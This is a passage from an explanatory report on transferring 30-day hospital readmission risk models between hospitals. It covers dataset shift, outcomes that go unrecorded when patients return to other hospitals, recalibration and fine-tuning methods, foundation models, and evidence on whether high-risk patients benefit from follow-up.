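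With this varied data, a correctly specified model eventually recovers the true risks, even if some lengths of stay are rare. Correctly specified means that the model's formula is able to express the true relationship between the inputs and the risk. For an invented example, suppose the true risk for one type of patient is:

risk = 10% + 30% / days in hospital

One hospital discharges these patients after one or two days and observes readmission risks of 40% and 25%. Another discharges them after three or four days and observes risks of 20% and 17.5%. Both fit a model in which risk is a + b / days, and with enough patients, both find that a is 10% and b is 30%. The difference in length of stay is a covariate shift, and a model fitted at either hospital still predicts correctly at the other.

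Now suppose both hospitals fit a straight line instead.

| Days in hospital | True risk | Line fitted to stays of 1–2 days | Line fitted to stays of 3–4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 17.5% | −5% | 17.5% |

Each line exactly fits the stays used to create it but is wrong for other stays, and one predicts a negative risk. If a crowded safety-net hospital used the second line from an academic hospital with spare beds, the model would predict a 25% readmission risk for patients sent home after one day, but 40% of them would return.

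Liu and colleagues propose weighting each discharged patient by 1 divided by the probability of discharge at that point in the stay. This stops the most common lengths of stay from dominating the fit. But a linear model still can't fit a curved relationship, so its predictions will be wrong for some stays. In a simple simulation with a misspecified model, the weights improved the predictions slightly.

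They also ran simulations based on patient records from an Indiana hospital, with 50 rounds of retraining. The typical error in predicted risk was about 9.5 percentage points when the hospital aimed for a target number of patients, and about 12 points under the best threshold policies. No hospital has tested the target-number approach on real patients. The true risks in the simulation also came from a formula much like the one the model was fitting, so the improvement is weak evidence about models whose form doesn't match the true risks.

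The theory also assumes that the model has every input that affects both length of stay and risk. If doctors keep frail patients longer but frailty is not in the record, a long stay partly indicates frailty, and how strongly depends on each hospital's discharge policy. This is an outcome shift, and no formula based on length of stay alone would be right at both hospitals. LACE is especially likely to have this problem because it has only four inputs.

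### Readmissions to other hospitals

A hospital that counts only the patients who return to its own beds will miss some readmissions. The rate it records is:

recorded rate = true rate × (1 − share of readmissions to other hospitals)

Suppose two groups of patients both have a true readmission rate of 20%, but 10% of readmissions in the first group and 40% in the second are to other hospitals. If the original hospital records only its own readmissions, it will record rates of 18% and 12%. A model trained on these records, with the group as an input, would predict these rates. If the hospital then phoned every patient with a predicted risk of at least 15%, it would phone everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

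Checking calibration against the same records would not reveal the error, because the predicted and recorded rates match. Without the group as an input, or anything correlated with it, the model would predict 15% for everyone, which is also too low, but equally so for both groups. Yan, Pencina and colleagues (2022), in *Observability and its impact on differential bias for clinical prediction models*, analyze this problem and warn that adding an input can bias a model if the completeness of the outcome data varies with that input. Insurance type is a likely example.

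National data suggest that the real differences between insurance groups are smaller than in this example. *Care fragmentation and readmission mortality and length of stay* (Turbow, Walker and colleagues, 2024) found that 24.0% to 25.7% of US adults' readmissions in 2018–2020 were to a different hospital. The paper doesn't give this share by insurance type, but it can be estimated from other figures in the paper. In 2019, Medicaid patients accounted for 22.2% of readmissions to a different hospital and 17.2% of readmissions to the same one. If a quarter of all readmissions are to a different hospital, the share for Medicaid patients is (0.25 × 22.2) / (0.25 × 22.2 + 0.75 × 17.2), or 30%.

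| Insurance | Estimated share of readmissions to another hospital | Recorded rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 21% | 15.8% |
| Medicare | 24% | 15.2% |
| Medicaid | 30% | 14.0% |
| None (self-pay) | 31% | 13.8% |

When many patients have scores near the cut-off, a difference of 2 percentage points between privately insured and uninsured patients is enough to change who gets a call. The shares also depend on whom researchers study. *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination* puts the share at 31.6% for Medicare patients with an average age of about 78. Black patients made up 13.5% to 14.8% of the readmissions to a different hospital and 11.5% of those to the same one.

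The share of readmitted patients who return to the same hospital can vary much more between individual hospitals than between insurance groups. Worcester Business Journal's *CHIA* (2024), a news article about the Massachusetts report, reports that this share was 77.8% statewide, 83.2% at UMass Memorial Medical Center, an academic hospital, and 50.6% at Athol Hospital, a small community hospital. If both hospitals had a true readmission rate of 16%, UMass Memorial would record 13.3% from its own data and Athol 8.1%. A perfectly accurate model would therefore seem to overestimate risk badly at Athol, and adjusting it to match Athol's own data would make it less accurate.

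Data from Veterans Health Administration (VHA) hospitals show this effect. *Private-Sector Readmissions for Inpatient Surgery in Veterans Health Administration Hospitals* divides 104 hospitals into halves by the share of their surgical patients' readmissions that were outside the VHA. This share averaged 16.1% in the first half and 28.6% in the second. When only readmissions to VHA hospitals were counted, the readmission rates were 11.6% and 9.7%, so the second half looked clearly better. When all readmissions were counted, the rates were 13.9% and 13.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

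It is unclear whether academic hospitals miss more readmissions than other hospitals. Of the 52 VHA hospitals with more outside readmissions, 16 were major teaching hospitals, compared with 11 of the 52 with fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Turbow and colleagues classify the hospital that received the patient, not the one that discharged her, so their figures don't show whether academic hospitals miss more. Direct figures for safety-net hospitals are also missing. The higher shares for Medicaid and uninsured patients suggest that these hospitals miss more readmissions than average, but a county hospital could miss fewer if it is the only one nearby that welcomes uninsured patients.

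A hospital can fill most of the gap with insurance claims or a state or regional database, as the Dallas researchers did. However, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, which used state data, notes that state databases omit readmissions in other states. It adds that readmissions are more likely to be missing for disadvantaged patients and those who get care in several places.

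### Deaths and returns without a readmission

Patients who die at home after discharge can't be readmitted, and hospitals can either include them in the readmission rate or leave them out. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 patients, and within 30 days 10 die at home and 27 of the others are readmitted. The readmission rate is 27% if the hospital counts everyone and 30% if it excludes those who died. The rate is 37% for death or readmission, the outcome LACE predicts. A model trained on one of these outcomes will look miscalibrated on another, even at the same hospital.

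The Dallas researchers excluded patients who died within 30 days. This is easy with past data, but a hospital calculating a score can't do it because it doesn't know who will die. Hospitals may also not hear about deaths at home and so count those patients as not readmitted. *Development and external validation of a prediction model for 90-day readmission*, a study of older patients with lung disease, reports that its hospitals recorded deaths after discharge inconsistently. Its researchers could not account for deaths and warn that the model may overestimate readmission risk for patients close to death.

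Differences in death rates can also make a good hospital look bad on readmission measures. Glance, Li and Dick (2017) explain in *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* that many clinicians think these measures are unfair to hospitals with low death rates, since patients who survive can come back. LACE has an advantage for choosing which patients to call because it predicts death as well as readmission. A very ill patient may have a low chance of readmission only because she is likely to die first, and she may need the call most.

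Many patients return to a hospital without being readmitted. In the US, a patient can spend a night in a hospital bed "under observation" and still count as an outpatient. A hospital that often uses observation will record fewer readmissions than one that admits the same patients. *Inpatient Readmissions and Emergency Department Visits within 30 Days* followed 2,453 patients who came back to an emergency department within 30 days of discharge, of whom 1,363 (56%) were admitted. Uninsured patients made up a larger share of those sent home from the emergency department than of those readmitted.

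Counting only readmissions tends to miss a larger share of poorer patients' returns. In *Association of Cumulative Colorectal Surgery Hospital Costs, Readmissions, and Emergency Department/Observation Stays*, patients with Medicaid or no insurance had 0.27 readmissions and 0.22 emergency visits or observation stays per operation, while privately insured patients had 0.163 and 0.053. A hospital that counted only readmissions would miss about 45% of the first group's returns and 25% of the second's.

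*Association of Insurance Type With Inpatient Surgical 30-Day Readmissions*, a study of several types of surgery at a safety-net hospital, compared patients who had Medicaid or no insurance with privately insured patients. After adjustment for frailty and the type of operation, the Medicaid and uninsured patients had 71% higher odds of an emergency visit or observation stay and 35% higher odds of readmission. The size of the difference may not apply to people with heart failure or pneumonia, because the study covered surgical patients.

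Observation stays also affect a model's inputs. The Tufts model uses a single input for any admission or overnight observation in the previous six months, and having had either raised the odds of readmission by 89%. If the target hospital counted only full admissions, patients who had been in only for observation would get scores that are too low. Emergency visits can be miscounted in a similar way when a model moves between an academic and a safety-net hospital.

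### Missing tests and diagnosis codes

Doctors order many blood tests only when they suspect a problem, so a missing result can be informative. Statisticians call this informative presence. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for using it in prediction models. In a conference summary of the review, Sisk, Lin and colleagues say it could make predictions more accurate. But the information may not transfer between hospitals, because a missing albumin test may mean at one hospital that the doctor saw no reason for concern, and at another that the patient left before anyone drew blood.

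Treating a missing result as normal can also cause errors, though they may be small. Suppose 20% of patients have low albumin and a readmission risk of 20%, and the rest have a risk of 10%. The source hospital tests everyone, so its model correctly predicts 10% for patients with a normal result. The target hospital tests a random half of its patients and treats the others as normal. The "normal" group now includes half of the patients with low albumin, so its true risk is 11.1%. The errors could be larger in a model with many such inputs.

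Adding an input for "test missing" is a common way to handle missing results, but it may treat some groups unfairly. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, a dissertation on models for emergency triage and palliative care, found that this method produced the largest gap between Black and White patients of any it compared. The result is from a single site and neither model predicted readmission, so it is only a reason to check readmission models for the same problem.

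Diagnosis codes depend on how thoroughly staff document illnesses. Suppose two hospitals each discharge 100 patients: 50 with no long-term illness and an 8% risk of readmission, 30 with a mild illness and a 12% risk, and 20 with a severe illness and a 25% risk. One hospital codes every illness, while the other codes only the severe ones.

| | Patients with no coded illness | Their readmission rate | Patients with a coded illness | Their readmission rate |
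|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes every illness | 50 | 8.0% | 50 | 17.2% |
| Codes only severe illness | 80 | 9.5% | 20 | 25.0% |

Both groups appear to do better at the hospital with thorough coding, even though the patients are identical. Butler and colleagues describe the same effect in cancer care, where more sensitive tests move patients into a different stage without changing their health. If the second hospital used the first one's model, the model would predict about 10 readmissions and the hospital would have about 13. A safety-net hospital with few coding staff could mistake this gap for an effect of poverty or poor care.

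Hospitals may differ greatly in how they code diagnoses. LACE and many other models use the Charlson score, which adds points for serious long-term illnesses. According to Trautwein and colleagues, more than 75% of the patients used to develop LACE in Ontario had a score of 0, compared with 25% of their patients at Tufts. In Dallas, at least half of readmitted patients had a score of 0, although their median age was about 65. Readmitted patients are usually sicker than average, so the Dallas group is unlikely to have had so much less long-term illness than Tufts patients in general. Many of their diagnoses were probably missing from the data used to calculate the score.

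Coding also changes over time. US hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, ICD-10-CM, in October 2015, and CHIA warns that this may have caused breaks in its trends for particular diagnoses. COVID-19 had no code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or respiratory distress. Even when the codes stay the same, changes in documentation and workflow can alter which data are available to a model, as *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* points out.

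## Refitting a model to the new hospital

If an imported model's predicted risks are still wrong after a hospital has checked how it extracts its inputs and outcomes, the hospital can correct the model using data from its own patients. Corrections range from changing one number to replacing the model with one trained locally. Changing more numbers can repair more kinds of shift, but it takes more patients to keep chance patterns out of the model. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* recommends measuring how the model performs on the new patients before correcting it.

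### Correcting the average risk

The simplest correction adds the same constant, δ, to every patient's log-odds of readmission:

new log-odds = δ + old log-odds

This multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. A hospital that knows only the two base rates can calculate the multiplier if it makes one assumption: readmitted patients have the same mix of recorded inputs at both hospitals, and so do patients who don't return. Bayes' theorem gives the odds for patients with inputs x:

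odds = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × (frequency of x among readmitted patients / frequency of x among other patients)

Under the assumption, only the first factor differs between the hospitals. In the transfer that Singh and colleagues studied, the base rate rose from 12.4% to 18.5%, so the multiplier is:

(0.185 / 0.815) / (0.124 / 0.876) = 1.604, or about 1.60

A predicted risk of 15% means odds of 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176. Multiplying by 1.604 gives 0.283, which is a risk of 0.283 / 1.283 = 22.1%. The same calculation changes 5% to 7.8% and 40% to 51.7%.

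The correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, so the AUC does not change. A hospital that calls its 100 highest-risk patients will call the same 100 people. If the hospital uses a fixed cut-off, however, the correction can change which patients are flagged. For example, a patient whose predicted risk rises from 15% to 22.1% now passes a cut-off of 20%.

The assumption can easily be wrong. If the hospitals differ only by a covariate shift, the original 15% was right and the "corrected" 22.1% is too high. Estimating δ from local predictions and outcomes is safer. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes the usual method, a logistic regression that keeps the old log-odds fixed and has δ as its only free parameter. The predicted number of readmissions then equals the actual number, and after a pure covariate shift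 the estimated δ is close to zero.

A hospital doesn't need many patients to estimate a single odds multiplier. By a standard approximation, a hospital with 1,000 discharges and a true multiplier of 1.60 would usually get an estimate between about 1.35 and 1.9. A patient with an original predicted risk of 15% would then get a corrected risk between 19% and 25%.

### Correcting the slope as well

Logistic recalibration estimates two numbers:

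new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A slope b below 1 pulls extreme predictions toward the middle, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. The method assumes that the inputs keep their relative importance, but their effects may all be stronger or weaker than before. The ranking of patients by predicted risk stays the same as long as b is positive.

The invented target hospital with 1,000 discharges, where every patient's risk was 1.5 times the prediction, shows what each correction achieves.

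| Original prediction | Actual rate | After correcting the average | After correcting average and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 30.0% | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 53.5% | 58.2% |

Correcting the average removes most of the error but leaves predictions for the top group 6.5 percentage points too low. A slope of 1.15 reduces that gap to about 2 points.

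Neither correction can assign different risks to patients whose original predictions were identical, such as a housed and an unhoused patient with the same record. They also cannot correct for an input whose effect has changed direction, as length of stay did between two of the Boston hospitals. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* calls the result of these methods "weak" calibration. "Strong" calibration would mean correct risks for every combination of inputs, which the paper describes as utopian.

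Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, tested these corrections on real patients, though the outcome was death within five years rather than readmission. Among 1,492 patients in London, a model from the rest of England predicted that 25% would die, and 19% did. Correcting the average prediction removed this difference. Among 235 patients in North East England, the model was already right on average, and the corrections did not make its predictions worse.

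### Reweighting and refitting selected inputs

The next step up changes the weights of individual inputs. One way is to reweight the source patients, as in the Boston psychiatric study, and retrain the model on them together with the target's patients. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, tested this approach in simulations. Local patients get a weight of 1. In the version used for the COPD patients, each source patient gets:

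weight = (source patients / target patients) × p / (1 − p)

Here p is again the estimated probability that the patient comes from the target hospital. The first factor keeps a large source hospital's weights on the same scale as the local ones. The retrained model also has a separate intercept for the target hospital, which corrects the average predicted risk.

Reweighting helps with covariate shift when the model's formula is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, because the line then fits best where the target's patients are. It can't correct an outcome shift in which the inputs' effects differ between the hospitals, which may be why it failed in Boston. It also fails when the source and target patients barely overlap. In one extreme simulation, every source patient's weight fell to zero, which left only the local data.

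A hospital that suspects particular inputs can refit just those:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …

Each x is a suspect input and each d is the change in its weight. Suppose the imported model adds 0.30 to the log-odds for each emergency visit, but visits at the safety-net hospital are a weaker sign of illness. With b at 1, a d of −0.10 reduces the weight to 0.20 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The method repairs an outcome shift only if the hospital picks the right inputs and records them. The method can also add a new input, such as housing, but *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in-hospital child mortality* points out that this amounts to developing a new model, which needs new external validation.

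Software can choose the inputs. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization*, split each weight into a shared part and deviations for particular groups of patients. Reduced to one level of groups, their approach is:

weight in group g = shared weight + deviation in group g

The fitting procedure penalizes every deviation, so a deviation with little support in the data shrinks to zero. The penalty is larger for smaller groups, and a group with one sixteenth of the patients gets twice the basic penalty. Jiang and colleagues grouped patients by diagnosis, but the groups could instead be hospitals. A hospital without access to the source's records could keep the original weights as the shared part and estimate only its own deviations.

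Elayan and colleagues compared most of these options in simulations. In the hardest case they describe in detail, the patients, the average risk and the weight of one input all differed between the two populations. The local sample was about the minimum size that guidelines recommend for developing a new model. Correcting only the average left a typical calibration slope of 0.75, so the predictions were too extreme. Reweighting gave a slope of 0.81, and a model trained only on local patients gave 0.73. Correcting the slope as well as the average brought the typical slope to between 0.95 and 1.00, but individual runs ranged from about 0.72 to 1.29, so a hospital with a single local sample could still end up with a poor slope.

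The local-only model also had the lowest AUC in that case. Where the two populations didn't differ at all, adding the other population's data raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 with the smallest samples and by less than 0.01 with samples four times as large. The patients were synthetic, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the exact numbers.

### Fine-tuning on local patients

Fine-tuning starts from the imported model's weights and adjusts all or many of them in small steps that reduce the prediction error on local patients:

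new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the local error

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using the gradient, which measures how the error changes as each weight changes. If the new hospital has too few patients, fine-tuning fits the model to noise in their data. With enough patients, it can correct for changes in how any recorded input relates to readmission, but it can't supply information missing from the records.

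Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, tested refitting with a language model built on NYUTron, using admission notes from four hospitals in one New York system. They compared a model fine-tuned on all four hospitals' notes with models fine-tuned on each hospital's own, and tested them on new patients from a later six-month period.

| Hospital | Own notes for fine-tuning | AUC, all hospitals' notes | AUC, own notes | Relative change | Calibration error, all → own |
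|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | −0.87% | 0.21 → 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | +0.25% | 0.22 → 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | +2.39% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | +11.74% | 0.42 → 0.22 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 0.25% to 11.74%, which leaves out the small loss at the largest hospital. These percentages are relative, so the 11.74% gain is a rise of 0.06 in AUC. Hospital 4, which had the least data, gained the most, but its model was still barely useful. The shared model had reached an AUC of 0.709 there on patients from the training years, so much of the problem came from the passage of time or the change to new patients. All four hospitals had supplied data for the original model, so the study tested specializing a shared model, not moving one to a new hospital.

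The calibration results may matter more. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, and 0.21 is very large at a hospital where about 15% of patients return. Predictions there can't be 21 points too low on average, so many must have been far too high. Giving every patient the hospital's average readmission rate would have produced an error close to zero. A one-number correction might therefore have improved calibration nearly as much as fine-tuning did, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test one.

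### Learning from several hospitals at once

Transfer learning uses one hospital's records to improve predictions at another. Abdel Hai, Weiner and colleagues, in *Spatial Knowledge Transfer with Deep Adaptation Network for Predicting Hospital Readmission*, used 20,471 patients with diabetes from Penn State's rural academic hospital system to improve a neural network for 37,091 at Temple's urban one in Philadelphia. Training minimizes this quantity:

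total loss = prediction error at Temple + 0.5 × distance between the hospitals

The network converts each patient's record into a list of numbers, and the distance measures how far apart the two hospitals' average lists are. Reducing it gives the layers that predict readmission similar inputs from both hospitals, but the patients' risks still differ. At Temple, 24% of patients were readmitted, compared with 8% at Penn State. As the researchers describe the method, the prediction error is calculated only on Temple's patients, so Penn State's readmissions don't directly train the model.

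The F1 score was 0.80 with Temple's data alone, 0.79 when the researchers pooled the two hospitals' data without adjustment, and 0.85 with the new method. These scores are hard to interpret. Sensitivity equals accuracy for all four models in the comparison, which suggests that the researchers averaged each measure over patients who were readmitted and patients who weren't. A rule that flags nobody would score about 0.70 on that kind of average. The researchers report neither AUC nor calibration.

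Domain generalization goes further and uses no data from the target hospital. Developers train a model on several hospitals and penalize differences between them, hoping that the patterns shared by all of them will also hold at a new one. In *Domain generalization for enhanced predictions of hospital readmission on unseen domains*, Abdel Hai, Weiner and colleagues trained a model on 201,688 patients with diabetes from urban, suburban, rural and mixed hospital systems. On 67,066 patients at a rural hospital that had supplied no training data, the model had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the baseline models. Performance peaked with three training sites, so a few varied hospitals may be enough. No such method can determine a new hospital's average risk in advance, so the hospital would still have to check it.

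### Models pretrained on health records

A newer option is a model that developers have pretrained on the records of up to millions of patients. Most of these models learn to predict the next event in a record, such as a test or a diagnosis, which requires no list of who was readmitted. The pretrained model converts a patient's history into a list of numbers, h, and the hospital fits only a small regression on top:

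log-odds = a + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + …

In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging result. They took a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients and continued its pretraining on local records at a children's hospital in Toronto and a general hospital in Boston. Averaged over eight prediction tasks, the model then needed only 128 local patients with known outcomes to match a conventional model trained on all the local data.

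A hospital needs more than 128 discharges to assemble this training set, because half of the 128 patients had the outcome. At a base rate of 18.5%, it needs about 350 discharges to find 64 readmissions. Training on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome also makes the model predict as if the base rate were 50%, so the hospital has to multiply the predicted odds by about 0.23 to get back to 18.5%. The continued pretraining needs many more records, but they don't need to include outcomes. Using 10% of the available records in Toronto and 40% in Boston was enough to perform about as well as a model pretrained entirely on local data.

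The results for readmission itself are modest. With all the labeled patients, the adapted model's AUC in Toronto was 0.804, compared with 0.783 for the conventional one. In Boston, the figures were 0.673 and 0.619, but the data contained only 259 readmissions among 44,055 patients, so the difference could be due to chance.

Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, got a worse result when they moved a different Stanford model to Columbia University's medical center in New York. They fitted the final regression locally but didn't continue the pretraining, and the model did worse than both the same type of model pretrained at Columbia and conventional local models. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' results, because without continued pretraining their model also fell slightly below the conventional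 one for readmission in Toronto (0.774).

Even models pretrained at Columbia predicted readmission only slightly better than conventional models when labeled patients were plentiful. The best pretrained model had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.765 for the best conventional model. With few labeled patients, the best pretrained model had a higher average AUC across all tasks (0.69 compared with 0.63), but its calibration error was twice as large (0.08 compared with 0.04). The pretrained models' AUCs differed less between patient groups, which is promising for a safety-net hospital, but race was missing from 62% of Columbia's records.

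Tests on outcomes other than readmission suggest how much local work a transferred model may need. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) moved a model from Boston to the University of Chicago to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. Software that looks for unusual patients flagged 48% of the Chicago stays and 9% of the Boston ones. The model performed worse in Chicago, but fine-tuning it on about 7,000 Chicago stays helped. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) predicted new diagnoses. More than 20% of medical codes didn't match between the two record systems, and a handful of local examples was enough only after the researchers aligned the codes.

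Some of these models can predict readmission with no labeled patients, by generating possible continuations of a patient's record. In *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025), the AUC rose from 0.679 for the smallest model to 0.740 for one with 9 million parameters, and hardly improved in models up to 28 times larger. Small models take little compute to train. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports about 10 hours of pretraining on four graphics processors for a model of that size, and another 20 hours to fine-tune it for readmission. But the fine-tuning used 140,466 examples, half of them readmissions. A hospital with a readmission rate of 18.5% would need about 380,000 discharges to collect that many readmissions.

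### Local training or a shared model

Training locally means choosing every weight to fit the hospital's own patients, with no imported model at all:

log-odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, with a and every b estimated from local data

Refitting can repair any shift in recorded inputs. *ClinicalBERT* (2019), which introduced an early language model for clinical notes, recommends that each hospital train the model on its own records. Tufts Medical Center similarly replaced LACE with a simple regression fitted to its own records, which raised the AUC by 0.04. Patients with 6 or more points on the Tufts score made up 18% of discharges and 36% of readmissions. The score gives points for being on the bone marrow transplant or cancer service, which no general-purpose score would weight correctly for Tufts.

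However, the comparison with LACE gives the local model an advantage. Trautwein and colleagues calculated both AUCs on the admissions they had used to set their own model's weights, while LACE kept its weights from Ontario. Refitting LACE's four components to the same admissions would have shown how much of the gain came from new inputs and how much from local weights.

A small hospital would have fewer patients than Tufts, so overfitting is its main risk. In North East England, the COPD model trained on only the 235 local patients had an AUC of 0.727 and a calibration slope of 0.29, while the imported model had an AUC of 0.786. With a slope of 0.29, two patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have actual odds that differ only about twofold.

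Local models also need upkeep. In their Temple study, Abdel Hai and colleagues found that F1 fell by 0.6% when a model was three years old, 3.5% at four years and 7% at five, and they suggest retraining every three years. Retraining from scratch isn't always best. Elayan and colleagues cite a national kidney injury model that did worse when researchers rebuilt it each year from the previous year's data than when they monitored it and chose an update as needed. A vendor may do this work for a shared model, but each new version can make the hospital's local correction obsolete. A hospital may also switch models, as San Francisco's public hospital did in 2024.

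A local model can also learn patterns that reflect a hospital's inequities rather than its patients' risk. At Tufts, 10% of patients with subsidized or no insurance were readmitted, compared with 11% of privately insured patients, but these figures include only readmissions to Tufts itself. Suppose 31% of the first group's readmissions and 21% of the second's were to other hospitals, as national estimates suggest for uninsured and privately insured patients. The true rates would then be 14.5% and 13.9%, reversing the order of the two groups. Tufts's final model didn't include insurance, but a more flexible model could easily learn such a pattern. It could also learn the hospital's admission policy, as in Butler and colleagues' asthma example.

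Correcting only the average risk gives some protection, because one constant can't lower the predicted risk of uninsured patients relative to everyone else's. But it leaves in place any such pattern the model learned at the source hospital. A hospital with a few hundred readmissions a year can sensibly start with a shared model trained at several varied hospitals, and correct the average risk against outcomes that include readmissions to other hospitals. It can then adjust the slope or a few inputs if the errors persist in new patients. Training from scratch makes more sense for a hospital with many thousands of discharges and staff who will still be there to maintain the model in three years.

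## Whether high-risk patients benefit from extra follow-up

Even a well-refitted model predicts only which patients are likely to be readmitted. A hospital with few follow-up places also needs to know how much follow-up would lower each patient's risk, and the patients at highest risk don't always benefit most.

Suppose a hospital has 100 places. The number of readmissions it averts is:

readmissions averted = places × risk without follow-up × relative reduction in risk

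If a hospital gives 100 follow-up places to patients with a 40% risk of readmission, and follow-up lowers that risk by 5% in relative terms, it averts 100 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 2 readmissions. If it gives them to patients with a 20% risk, and follow-up lowers that risk by 25%, it averts 100 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 5. Choosing the high-risk patients would avert more readmissions only if follow-up lowered their risk by more than 12.5%. If the relative reduction were the same for everyone, choosing the patients with the highest risk would always avert the most readmissions.

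Steventon and Billings (2017), in *Preventing hospital readmissions*, argue that hospitals should consider a patient's capacity to benefit, which they call "impactibility", as well as risk. The two can easily differ. Calls from a nurse may not keep a patient with end-stage heart failure from returning, but they may help a patient at moderate risk who would return only because she misunderstood her prescriptions.

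In an extreme case, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted planned returns as readmissions in their model from a Taiwanese hospital, described in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*. In the model's top tier of 951 discharges, 81% of patients came back within 30 days. But the most important input by far was a label for planned admissions or discharges, and 74% of patients with that label returned. Many of them probably had an appointment for more treatment, which extra follow-up should not try to prevent. Refitting the model without these discharges lowered its AUC from 0.816 to 0.726.

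### Estimating the benefit

For patients with recorded inputs x, the benefit of follow-up is a difference between two risks:

benefit(x) = P(readmission | x, no follow-up) − P(readmission | x, follow-up)

A readmission score estimates at most one of two risks, a patient's risk with extra follow-up and the risk without it. No one can observe the same patient under both kinds of care, so researchers have to estimate the other risk from similar patients who received the alternative. Random assignment is the most reliable way to create these comparisons because it makes the two groups alike on average, even in factors missing from the medical record, such as housing.

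A comparison without randomization can be badly wrong. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which insures its patients and runs their hospitals, offers follow-up through its Transitions Program. In *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*, Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) studied lower-risk patients discharged between 2019 and 2022. Of those referred to the program, 12.5% returned to the hospital or died within 30 days, compared with 9.9% of the others. After adjustment for recorded differences between the groups, the referred patients' risk was still 15% higher. The program's follow-up calls are unlikely to have harmed anyone. Case managers had chosen some of the referred patients by hand, and they probably chose the ones they were worried about.

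Trials also need many patients. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the readmission rate from 20% to 15%. To detect a fall from 40% to 38%, it needs about 9,300 in each group. Finding out how the benefit varies from patient to patient takes even more, so few hospitals could do it alone.

### The San Francisco program

Zuckerberg San Francisco General built its program around heart failure, which caused more than 40% of its unplanned readmissions. The program began with a six-month pilot on one inpatient service. A paper checklist reminded staff to clear excess fluid before discharge, to prescribe medication that suited the patient's circumstances, and to book primary care and cardiology visits within seven days. A "Heart Team" of specialists in heart failure, primary care, addiction, palliative care and social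 medicine looked after the patients at highest risk. The team found these patients by word of mouth.

The hospital then moved the checklist into its electronic record and used Epic's readmission model to find high-risk patients. The Heart Team met monthly to plan care for those with the highest scores. Every heart failure patient got a referral to the heart failure clinic, so the score affected only which referrals had priority and whom the team discussed.

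*Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* reports that the heart failure readmission rate at a San Francisco safety-net hospital fell from 27.9% before the program to 23.9% afterwards. The researchers compared the hospital with five other safety-net hospitals in California, adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses. Before the program, the odds of readmission were 58% higher in San Francisco than at the other hospitals. Afterwards, they fell significantly faster in San Francisco than at the other hospitals (odds ratio 0.91 per year, 95% confidence interval 0.84–0.98).

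The death rate among heart failure patients was 18% lower than in the three years before the program. This is reassuring, because a hospital can also reduce readmissions by not admitting patients who need a bed. But the confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 32% reduction. The researchers also had no data on deaths at the other hospitals, and better heart failure treatment in general could explain some of the improvement.

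The racial gap in readmissions also closed. In 2018, 33.5% of Black heart failure patients were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 28.1% of all heart failure patients, according to Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital's *2024 Application Summary for Bernard J. Tyson National Award* (2024). By 2022 there was no significant difference. The application also reports that some doctors had been reluctant to prescribe the best medication to patients they expected to miss appointments, for example because of homelessness or drug use. A checklist that recommends the same treatment for everyone could narrow the gap without predicting anyone's risk of readmission.

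The program also let the health system keep $7.2 million in performance payments over six years. The digital tools cost about $1 million to develop, not including other costs such as the Heart Team's time.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the model's effect from that of standardized care. They recommend that other hospitals start with the decision-support tools, which are simpler and don't need AI. The hospital first met its readmission targets in 2018, the year the program began, so the earliest gains probably came from the checklist and the team. The results show that a safety-net hospital can improve, but they are weak evidence that a risk score helped.

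### Which patients the model's figures describe

Epic's model had a positive predictive value of 21.3% in San Francisco, which is too low to be a figure for heart failure patients at discharge. The model's AUC of 0.72 and sensitivity of 79.7% suggest which patients the figure does describe.

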